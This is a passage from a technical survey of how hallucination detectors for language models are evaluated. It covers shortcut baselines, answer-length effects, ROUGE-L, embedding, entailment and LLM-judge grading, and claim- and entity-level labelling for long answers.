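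Splitting by question does not remove clues in the responses themselves. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, each pair containing one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated answer to the same question. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0. Question difficulty cannot explain this gap, and a detector could score well on these pairs by flagging the longer answer.

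### Baselines that see only the shortcut

The simplest way to find such shortcuts is to build a classifier that can use nothing else. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) did this for RAGTruth in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth's three tasks have very different hallucination rates, so they wrote a rule that predicts a hallucination whenever the task is to describe structured data. On Llama-2-7B's responses, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, then a leading detector, combines the model's attention to the supplied document with a measure of how strongly the model's stored knowledge affects its output. Two versions of it had reached 0.733 and 0.746.

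| RAGTruth task (Llama-2-7B) | Responses hallucinated | ReDeEP, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing structured data | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Both detectors score higher on the combined data than on any single task. The combined AUROC also compares responses from different tasks, so a detector can raise it by giving higher scores to responses from the task with the most hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that the activations make the task easy to identify: a linear probe trained to detect structured data in the prompt did so perfectly. The problem comes from pooling the tasks, not from RAGTruth, which reported results for each task separately. The linear probe used to detect hallucinations also had some success within each task,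 so not all of its performance came from identifying the task.

Van Dijk tested simple baselines on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for detecting correct answers, which is equivalent to 0.64 for detecting hallucinations, so longer answers were more often wrong. Van Dijk describes the baselines as close to chance or weakly reversed, but a detector can use a reversed signal just as well. Length was still far below the 0.835 that van Dijk's probe reached using attention patterns. Prompt length, the number of digits and final punctuation were all within 0.06 of chance.

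Van Dijk also shuffled the labels, which brought the length baseline to 0.50. This is a useful check on the evaluation procedure, but it cannot rule out shortcuts. A shortcut is a real association between the labels and some irrelevant feature, and shuffling destroys it along with every other association.

A more revealing check used attention patterns from the prompt alone. These gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for patterns from the answer, so more than 70% of the margin above chance was available before the model had written anything. Van Dijk suggests that some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous prompts, though the probe may simply be detecting hard questions. That could still be useful for deciding when to warn a user, but it would not raise within-question AUROC.

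Answer length is often a strong predictor of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the average length of the sampled answers, or how much their length varied, could match or beat semantic entropy, a well-known detector that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782, but only 0.449 on short, targeted questions, where the answers hardly varied in length. When a dataset pools several tasks, length can also reveal which task an answer came from. *HALT* (2026), for example, combines tasks with mostly single-sentence answers and others whose answers average up to 246 words.

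One remedy is to compare only responses of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts responses into four equal groups by length and calculates AUROC within each. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four, so length cannot account for much of its performance. The score fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of responses, but that group contained only 31 responses.

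### Transfer to other datasets

Testing a probe on a second dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to build a baseline for. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA. The probe classified 82% of held-out items correctly, but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

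They then trained probes on about 40 datasets covering many kinds of task. Accuracy on three unseen kinds of task rose to about 70% for Llama-2-7B and 77% for Mistral-7B. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. They took these results as evidence that models may represent truthfulness in a similar way across tasks. However, many of the false answers were wrong multiple-choice options or text written by GPT models. The probed model did not generate these answers, so the results may not extend to its own errors.

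Later results with less varied training data were worse. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, and all of them scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They trained on one dataset at a time, so this does not contradict the benefit of variety. Van Dijk trained separate probes on four datasets and found no attention head that was important in all four. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads only the question and answer. It transferred well to three question sets and somewhat less well to CoQA, which is conversational. The detector does not use the answering model's activations, so we can't infer from it whether probes would transfer in the same way.

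Detectors that need little or no training can have the same problem if researchers tune their settings on one dataset. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend tuning every detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another, even if its developers describe it as unsupervised.

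## Grading short answers against a reference

Source benchmarks with short reference answers can supply thousands of questions, so researchers usually grade the responses automatically. They may search for the reference answer in the response, count shared words, compare embeddings, test whether the reference entails the response, or have a language model judge it. These methods often give different grades, even for simple answers.

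*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example in which a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model responds, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The response gives the expected year and correctly adds the author's name, so its label under factual correctness should be 0 (not hallucinated). Labelling it 1 would be a false positive, while labelling a hallucinated response 0 would be a false negative.

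Valjakka and colleagues tested every type of grader except the first against human labels. They took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answer each one. One person labelled all 900 responses for factual correctness and marked 401 as hallucinated.

### Substring match

The simplest grader labels a response 0 if it contains the reference answer and 1 if it doesn't. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) used this rule to label the data for a detector based on the probabilities of the words a model considered. The comparison ignored case but not differences in punctuation or spacing. For TriviaQA, any of the official alternative answers counted as a match, while the other two question sets had only one reference answer per question.

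The *Pride and Prejudice* response contains "1813", so it correctly gets a 0. Extra words don't prevent a match. A typical false positive is a correct answer whose wording or punctuation differs from the reference. For example, the response "US Highway 60" does not contain the reference "U.S. Highway 60". A short reference can match by accident, which produces a false negative. If the question asks which country has Muscat as its capital and the model says "Romania", the response gets a 0 because "Romania" contains "Oman".

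Goldshtein and colleagues list several weaknesses of their labels:

- A response can be wrong overall and still contain the right string. The rule does not check any other claim in it.
- When the question comes with a passage, a model can get credit for repeating the right string from the passage without answering the question.
- The rule has no separate category for abstentions. It labels them 1 unless they happen to contain the reference answer.
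- The open-weight models kept generating after they had marked the end of their answer, because the researchers had turned off the usual stopping rule. Every response ran to exactly 100 tokens, and a match anywhere in that text was enough for a 0.

The last problem is easy to overlook because users normally never see the text after the end marker, but that text could cause a wrong answer to be graded as correct. The researchers have not measured how often this happened or compared their labels with human labels, so the error rate is unknown.

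### ROUGE-L with a threshold

ROUGE-L was designed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has ℓ words, the response *n* and the reference *m*, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (*n* + *m*).

This is the harmonic mean of ℓ/*n*, the share of the response that matches, and ℓ/*m*, the share of the reference that matches. The grader labels a response 1 if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) used 0.3 in their work on a detector called semantic density, and several other papers used 0.5.

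The *Pride and Prejudice* response has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or about 0.15. Its label is 1 at either threshold, which is a false positive. Any *n*-word response that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(*n* + 1), so all such responses of six or more words fail at 0.3, no matter how accurate they are.

False negatives occur when a wrong answer has the same form as the right one. For example, a model asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the response passes at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the label depends on whether a score of exactly 0.5 passes. Yin and colleagues (2024) accept a score of at least 0.5, but Chao Chen and colleagues (2024), who developed the INSIDE detector, require more than 0.5.

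| Response | Reference | Right label | Substring match | ROUGE-L at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by…" | 1813 | 0 | 0 | 1 (score 0.15) |
| "23 episodes" | 24 episodes | 1 | 1 | 0 (score 0.50) |
| "Elevation", as something a topographic map shows | Relief | 0 | 1 | 1 (score 0) |
| "Romania" | Oman | 1 | 0 | 1 (score 0) |

Valjakka and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed best with their human labels at thresholds of 0.03 to 0.07, far below the customary 0.3 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.06, a response that contains a one-word reference can be up to 32 words long and still pass. The best threshold was lowest for Mistral-7B, which gave longer answers.

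Lowering the threshold does not make ROUGE-L a good grader, because a wrong response can then pass by sharing very few words with the reference. At the best thresholds, kappa with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, and 197 of the 245 errors were false negatives. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same responses they used to measure agreement, which inflated kappa. When they chose them on separate responses, kappa was 0.35 to 0.47.

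### Embedding similarity

An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Some graders compare one embedding of the whole response with one of the reference. BERTScore instead matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two sentences. Each grader labels the response 1 if the similarity is too low. Yang and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 on BLEURT when creating training data for their detector, while Chao Chen and colleagues required a similarity above 0.9 between whole-text embeddings. The scales differ, so the second rule is not necessarily stricter.

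Similarity scores should do better than word counts on pairs such as "elevation" and "relief". For the *Pride and Prejudice* response, the label depends on the measure and its threshold. Only one of the response's twelve words, "1813", has an exact counterpart in the reference, which tends to lower the score. The response could therefore be a false positive, as it was with ROUGE-L.

False negatives are a more basic problem. Wrong answers are often the same kind of thing as the right one, such as another year or city. "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" are close in meaning by almost any measure, but the grader needs to detect the difference.

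In practice, embeddings have not been a clear improvement. With the best threshold for each model, BERTScore reached a kappa of 0.39 to 0.49 on the 900 responses, about the same as ROUGE-L. *The Illusion of Progress* compared both measures with labels from an LLM judge. ROUGE-L was better at identifying the responses that the judge had labelled 1, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama's answers and 0.83 for Mistral's, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore.

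### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first, if true, establishes the second. To grade a response, Valjakka and colleagues put the reference first and the response second, and labelled the response 1 if the probability was below 0.5. Their model was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 trained on six entailment datasets.

The *Pride and Prejudice* response should fail this test. The bare reference "1813" does not establish that Jane Austen wrote the novel, or even that the year relates to a novel. A strict entailment test checks whether a response is faithful to the reference, so when the target is factual correctness, almost any correct full sentence becomes a false positive. On the 900 responses, the model made 474 errors, of which 468 were false positives. It wrongly flagged 94% of the correct responses. False positives made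 up over 98% of its errors for each of the three answering models.

A false negative occurs when the entailment model wrongly judges a claim to be supported, for instance by treating 23 and 24 episodes as equivalent. This happened only six times. Lowering the threshold helped somewhat, but even at the best value, which was 0.01 for all three answering models, kappa was only 0.22 to 0.40. Reversing the two texts would make the grader test whether the response establishes the reference. It would then accept true additions, but also false ones such as "Paris, founded in 1887".

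### LLM judges

An LLM judge's grading rule is a set of written instructions. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. The prompt contained the question, the reference answers, the response and a few graded examples, and the model had to reply "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". One example marks a full sentence about Robert Downey Jr. as correct when the reference is only his name. A judge that follows this example would give the *Pride and Prejudice* response a 0. It should also accept "elevation" and reject "23 episodes", but no ROUGE-L threshold can do both.

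A judge's typical errors depend on its instructions. If the prompt requires the reference to support every claim, the judge will flag Jane Austen's name, which is a false positive under factual correctness. If the prompt only asks whether the response matches the reference, the judge may not check the rest of the response, and "Paris, founded in 1887" can become a false negative. Without a search tool, a judge has to verify such details from memory, which may also be wrong.

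### What happens to detectors when the labels change

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the grader affects the apparent quality of detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with the GPT-4o-mini judge, then calculated each detector's AUROC under both sets of labels.

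They first compared the two graders with human labels. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with a kappa of 0.799 between them. ROUGE-L and the judge each flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, including refusals. But only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's flags were right, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. These figures imply that 70 of the 200 answers were hallucinated, and that ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers and the judge 24. The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as having high precision at one point, but its results and abstract show the opposite. Kappa with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge.

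The researchers chose answers that the two graders disagreed on, so ROUGE-L would probably look better on a random sample. But ROUGE-L was still far too strict on the full set. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, while the judge accepted 39.0%.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three question sets, for prompts without examples. Besides the two entropy measures introduced earlier, it includes perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words it generates. EigenScore compares the model's activations across several sampled answers, while LogDet and eRank measure how varied the activations are within a single answer.

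| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
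| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

All six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's. On Llama's answers, three did worse and three did slightly to moderately better, so ROUGE-L labels do not always inflate results. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure. As a share of the starting value, the fall was 31%.

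The last row explains much of the pattern. Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on both models. ROUGE-L marks long answers as hallucinated whether or not they are, so a detector that only measures length can predict its labels. EigenScore and eRank gave scores that correlated with answer length at 0.76 to 0.89, and they had some of the largest drops. The researchers had adapted eRank for this task themselves, and they present it as an example of how poor labels can mislead a detector's developers. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank reached 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels but only 0.678 with the judge's.

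Length was still informative under the judge's labels, and on Mistral's answers it did better than four of the six detectors. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. This remaining signal may be genuine, because longer answers are more likely to contain an error.

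The examples also brought the two sets of labels closer, because they made the form of the models' answers more like the reference. For Mistral, EigenScore's drop shrank from 0.161 to 0.066. The prompt without examples had already asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often gave longer answers anyway. An instruction to be brief is therefore not enough to make ROUGE-L reliable.

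These comparisons treat the judge's labels as the better standard. The human study supports this for one model and one question set, though about a quarter of the judge's flags in that study were wrong. The exact size of each drop is therefore uncertain, but the advantage that ROUGE-L labels give to long answers follows from the formula.

### The same judge under two criteria

Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge leaves open what the label means. Valjakka and colleagues had seven judges grade the same 900 responses under different prompts. In the first prompt, they told the judges to grade faithfulness to the reference without using outside knowledge. In the second, they told the judges to grade factual correctness, explained that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily contradicted by it, and led them through a series of yes-or-no questions.

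The table compares the results with the human labels, which are based on factual correctness. Each range covers the three answering models, and the error counts cover all 900 responses.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
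| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had accepted. The prompt told it to flag unsupported claims, and it apparently took the instruction literally, so this result does not make it a poor judge. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much more as if the criterion were factual correctness. The experiments do not explain the difference. A researcher who wanted faithfulness labels might well prefer GPT-5.4's. Switching judges while keeping the same prompt could change the criterion without anyone noticing.

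With the factual prompt, these two judges performed similarly. Their best kappa values approached the 0.808 between the two human annotators, though agreement on Mistral-7B's answers remained lower. False positives fell for every judge, but false negatives rose, because a judge that accepts additions also accepts some false ones. For most judges, the drop in false positives outweighed the rise in false negatives.

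With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated responses. All seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle real responses.

### Separating the criterion from the prompt's structure

The factual prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have helped by itself. The researchers therefore wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual correctness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four prompts. The values are kappa with the human labels for all 900 responses.

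| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factuality raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual prompt made little difference, and adding it to the faithfulness prompt reduced agreement, perhaps because the judge applied the wrong criterion more consistently. A more detailed factual prompt, tested separately, brought no consistent improvement. Most of the gain seems to come from one plain sentence stating that true additions are acceptable.

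When the researchers deleted additions from the answers, the false-positive rate with the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports the same conclusion. The judge stopped flagging 45 correct answers and started flagging 4 others. Additions therefore explain more than half, but not all, of the false positives in this test.

Even the best judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer responses. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 4–5% of responses of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete responses of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of another 258 responses that were cut off at the output limit, most of them answers to TruthfulQA questions. The two human annotators also agreed with each other less often on the cut-off responses, so some of the difficulty lies in the responses themselves.

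The study covers only English questions with short references, and the three answering models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Stronger models may make subtler errors that are harder for a judge to catch. One annotator's labels serve as the standard throughout, and a second person checked only a third of them. The factual prompt also repeats several of the annotators' rules, such as how to label vague answers, so part of the agreement comes from shared conventions. The study has no human labels for reference faithfulness, so it cannot show how accurately the judges applied that criterion. These limits make the exact kappa values hard to generalise, but they cast little doubt on the main effect, which was large for most judges and appeared in all three question sets for GPT-5-mini.

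### What a judge prompt has to specify

A judge should receive the question, every accepted answer and the full response. The question matters because a reference such as "1813" means little without it. For labels based on factual correctness, the instructions should then settle the following points:

- The prompt should state the criterion in full, including that it covers the whole response and that the reference's silence on a point is not evidence against it.
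- The judge needs to know how to check added details, whether from memory, by searching or from supplied documents, and what to do when it cannot confirm them. A separate "undecided" verdict is safer than forcing a guess.
- Different wording, spelling or units can still express the right answer. The prompt should say how much rounding is acceptable, and whether a broader answer such as "the early nineteenth century" will do.
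- Responses that name several candidates need their own rule. Otherwise a model can pass by mentioning the right answer alongside wrong ones.
- If the judge believes that the reference is wrong or out of date, it should report the conflict so that a person can check it.
- Abstentions and responses that stop partway through should get their own verdicts, which the researcher can convert into labels later.

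Researchers also need to keep the judge's exact version fixed, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave such different labels with the same prompt. Before labelling a full dataset, they should test the prompt on real responses that people have labelled under the same criterion. The sample should include long answers and correct answers with both true and false additions, because judges differ most on these cases.

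## Labelling long answers by claim, span or whole response

A short answer usually contains one main claim, so one label is enough. A long answer may contain dozens, some true and some false, so the researcher has to decide which unit of text each label describes. Suppose a model writes, "Jack Higgins was born in Newcastle in 1929. He published The Eagle Has Landed in 1976." The only error is the publication year, which should be 1975.

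| Unit | Labels for this answer |
|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 |
| Sentence | 0 for the first, 1 for the second |
| Claim | 0 for the birthplace, birth year and authorship; 1 for the publication year |
| Span (a marked stretch of text) | 1 for "1976" |
| Word or token | 1 for "1976", 0 for the other 15 words |

Converting labels for smaller units into labels for larger ones only takes a rule for combining them. The reverse is exact only when the label is 0, because every part of a clean response is clean. A label of 1 doesn't show which parts are wrong. Claim labels are also hard to convert into token labels, because splitting an answer into claims usually means rewriting it. For example, "He published" becomes "Jack Higgins published", which no longer lines up with the original tokens.

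### Labelling claim by claim

The usual procedure comes from two methods for measuring the factuality of long answers. *FActScore* (2023) checks an answer against a chosen knowledge source. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, was released with the LongFact prompts in 2024 and uses web search. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
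2. In some versions, the model then removes claims that do not help to answer the question. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, label claims from LongFact answers, and Qin and colleagues check only the relevant ones.
3. The grader looks for evidence. For SAFE, as Bang and colleagues describe it, this means GPT-3.5 with access to Google Search.
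4. The grader marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, or simply as supported or not.

Sentences would be easier to extract than claims, but *FactSelfCheck* (2025) notes that the number of facts per sentence varies widely and that one false fact can appear in several sentences. A sentence's truth may also depend on what came before it.

For a response *y* that yields a set of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, FActScore is

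*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*],

where the sum runs over the facts *a* in *A*. The share of claims labelled 1 is therefore 1 − *f*(*y*). A claim that the source contradicts and a claim that it never mentions both count against the response. This is reference faithfulness with a much larger reference than a short answer key.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information, and every fact matters equally. The last is the least realistic, since a wrong drug dose and a wrong middle name each count as one error.

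The choice of evidence source can also change the labels. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to be more factual, followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, and it concluded that the change had very little effect. But the correlation was lower for unsupported claims, which become the hallucination labels, and a correlation can be high even if one source consistently produces more of them.

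### Claims that nobody can verify

Suppose a grader checks two answers with 20 claims each. In answer A it finds 15 claims supported, 2 contradicted and 3 unverifiable. In answer B it finds 17 supported and 3 unverifiable.

| Unverifiable claims are | Answer A, claims labelled 1 | Answer B, claims labelled 1 | Answer B, if one bad claim is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted as false | 25% | 15% | 1 |
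| counted as true | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| dropped | 12% | 0% | 0 |

Counting claims that a search neither supports nor contradicts as false catches invented details, which often have no sources about them. It also mislabels true but obscure claims, so a detector trained on the labels may learn to flag obscurity. Counting them as true means that a made-up court case gets the label 0 (not hallucinated) if no source contradicts it. Dropping them gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real use, where the detector will still have to score such claims.

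FActScore counts unconfirmed claims as false, and so do Obeso and colleagues. Their instructions make the "Insufficient Information" label more likely, because they tell the annotating model to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose that label if it cannot confirm one.

The best way to label a claim that a search can't confirm depends on how easy the claim would be to confirm if it were true. A real journal article or appeal-court ruling almost always appears in a search, so failing to find one is good evidence that the model invented it. Failing to confirm how many children a minor official had is only weak evidence of that. Keeping a separate "unverifiable" verdict lets researchers report how much the results change with each way of labelling these claims.

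### Entities and tokens

Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that could warn while the model was still writing, so they needed a label for every token. They annotated entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. Entities have clear boundaries, and a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

To get enough examples, the researchers wrote LongFact++, a prompt set about ten times the size of LongFact. It covers narrow topics, people's lives, research literature and landmark court cases. They also requested as many specific details as possible, so the answers are dense with checkable entities and probably contain more errors than ordinary answers.

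Claude 4 Sonnet had to copy each entity word for word from the response before checking it on the web. An entity counts as supported only if it is correct in context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery should not count as supported. The annotating model can also hallucinate, for example by flagging a sentence that is not in the response, so the researchers discarded any span they could not match to the original text.

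Every token inside a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, and all other tokens get 0. The zeros include ordinary connecting words, supported entities and any errors that Claude missed. The median span is only five tokens long, but Claude tends to mark a whole phrase when the error doesn't fit in an entity. For example, a response might say that the Senate never ratified an agreement because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. Jackson is a real senator, so the error, if there is one, is in the claim that his opposition was the reason.

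Even a short span can be wider than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. To deal with this, the researchers trained their probes with a loss that has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for token *i*, *y*ᵢ is that token's label, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens, with entity tokens weighted ten times as heavily as the rest. The right-hand sum runs over the annotated spans *s* and uses only the highest score in each, so one high-scoring token is enough for a hallucinated span, but every token in a supported span has to score low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, which gradually shifts the emphasis from the token labels to the spans.

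### How good the entity labels are

Besides the 50 spans that a person checked, Obeso and colleagues ran a larger test. They had a language model rephrase passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 specific errors into 100 of them. Their pipeline caught 729, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every span it extracted that contained an inserted error, so the only errors it missed were those it never extracted. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text.

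A false-positive rate of 15.8% can produce many wrong hallucination labels when most entities are correct. If one entity in five were false, 1,000 entities would include 200 errors, of which the pipeline would catch 161. It would also flag 126 of the 800 correct entities, so 44% of its hallucination labels would be wrong. The actual share depends on how often the model errs, and the researchers warn that Wikipedia material is probably easier to check than natural hallucinations.

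They also had Claude Opus 4 label 224 of the test responses. The probes' AUROC was about 0.01 higher when measured against these labels, so the result does not depend on which of the two models did the annotation. The labels could still be wrong, since two models from one company may well make the same mistakes.

### Results with entity labels

The table gives AUROC on responses from Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions that the researchers kept out of training. A LoRA probe adds small trainable adapters to the language model, while a linear probe leaves it unchanged.

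| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

The paper's headline comparison for LongFact is 0.90 for the LoRA probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was designed for short answers, so the researchers adapted it by cutting the response off just before each entity, sampling ten continuations and measuring how much their meanings differed. Continuations can differ because the model could reasonably mention several things next, so some of the measured uncertainty is unrelated to error. However, the linear probe leads perplexity and entropy, which need no continuations, by almost as much.

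Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the LoRA probe missed 28% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported ones. These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels. Claude also produced the long-form training labels, so a probe could raise its score by reproducing Claude's mistakes. Scores on TriviaQA are higher partly because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

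Labels from short answers were a poor substitute for long-form labels. On LongFact, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

Which model had written the training text mattered much less. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's own responses or on those of Llama-3.1-8B, with differences of at most 0.02. This direct comparison shows that the probe could learn from another model's text, but it covers only one pair of models and only natural responses, so it does not extend to answers deliberately written to be false.

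### Two papers that seem to disagree

Two papers from 2025 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's hidden states can predict the factuality of its long answers. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, reports that hidden states are highly predictive of factuality. Their probe performed about as well as methods that sample many responses, with up to 100 times less computation. Qin and colleagues report that internal states cannot reliably separate true claims from false ones.

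The two papers made their labels in similar ways, so the labels may not be the explanation. According to Shin's (2026) seminar slides on the Han paper, an auxiliary language model splits each answer into claims, and an automatic fact-checker, such as one that searches Wikipedia or the web, gives each claim a binary label. Qin and colleagues also split answers into claims and checked them by web search. They apparently used Llama-3-8B, the model that wrote the answers, for both steps, which probably made their labels noisier.

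Noise cannot be the main reason, because Qin and colleagues also trained a probe on labels made the same way. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on LongFact and 77.0% on biographies, where guessing would give 50%. The papers differ mostly in what they call internal states. Qin and colleagues use the term for the probability and entropy of the output tokens, while Han and colleagues use it for the activations, which are also the input to Qin's probe.

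Qin and colleagues found token probabilities no better than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 for perplexity and entropy on LongFact. The unit of the label may explain the difference. A claim runs to many tokens, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased it differently, whereas an entity leaves less room for rephrasing. But Qin and colleagues also tried using only the entity tokens in each claim, which did not help, so label quality or the choice of model may have contributed.

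Obeso and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested both kinds of signal against the same labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, activations scored 0.87 and the other signal scored 0.71.

### From claims to a label for the whole response

Many detectors give one score per response, so testing them requires one label per response. The most common rule is to label a response hallucinated if it contains any hallucinated span. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applies this rule to the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the share of responses labelled hallucinated ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. RAGTruth's annotators had classified errors as conflicts with the documents or additions to them, and as evident or subtle. Shen acknowledges that the binary label discards these distinctions.

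An advantage of the rule is that annotators only need to agree that an error exists, not where it starts and ends. Its main weakness is the length effect mentioned earlier. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *q* of being false, the response gets the label 1 with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

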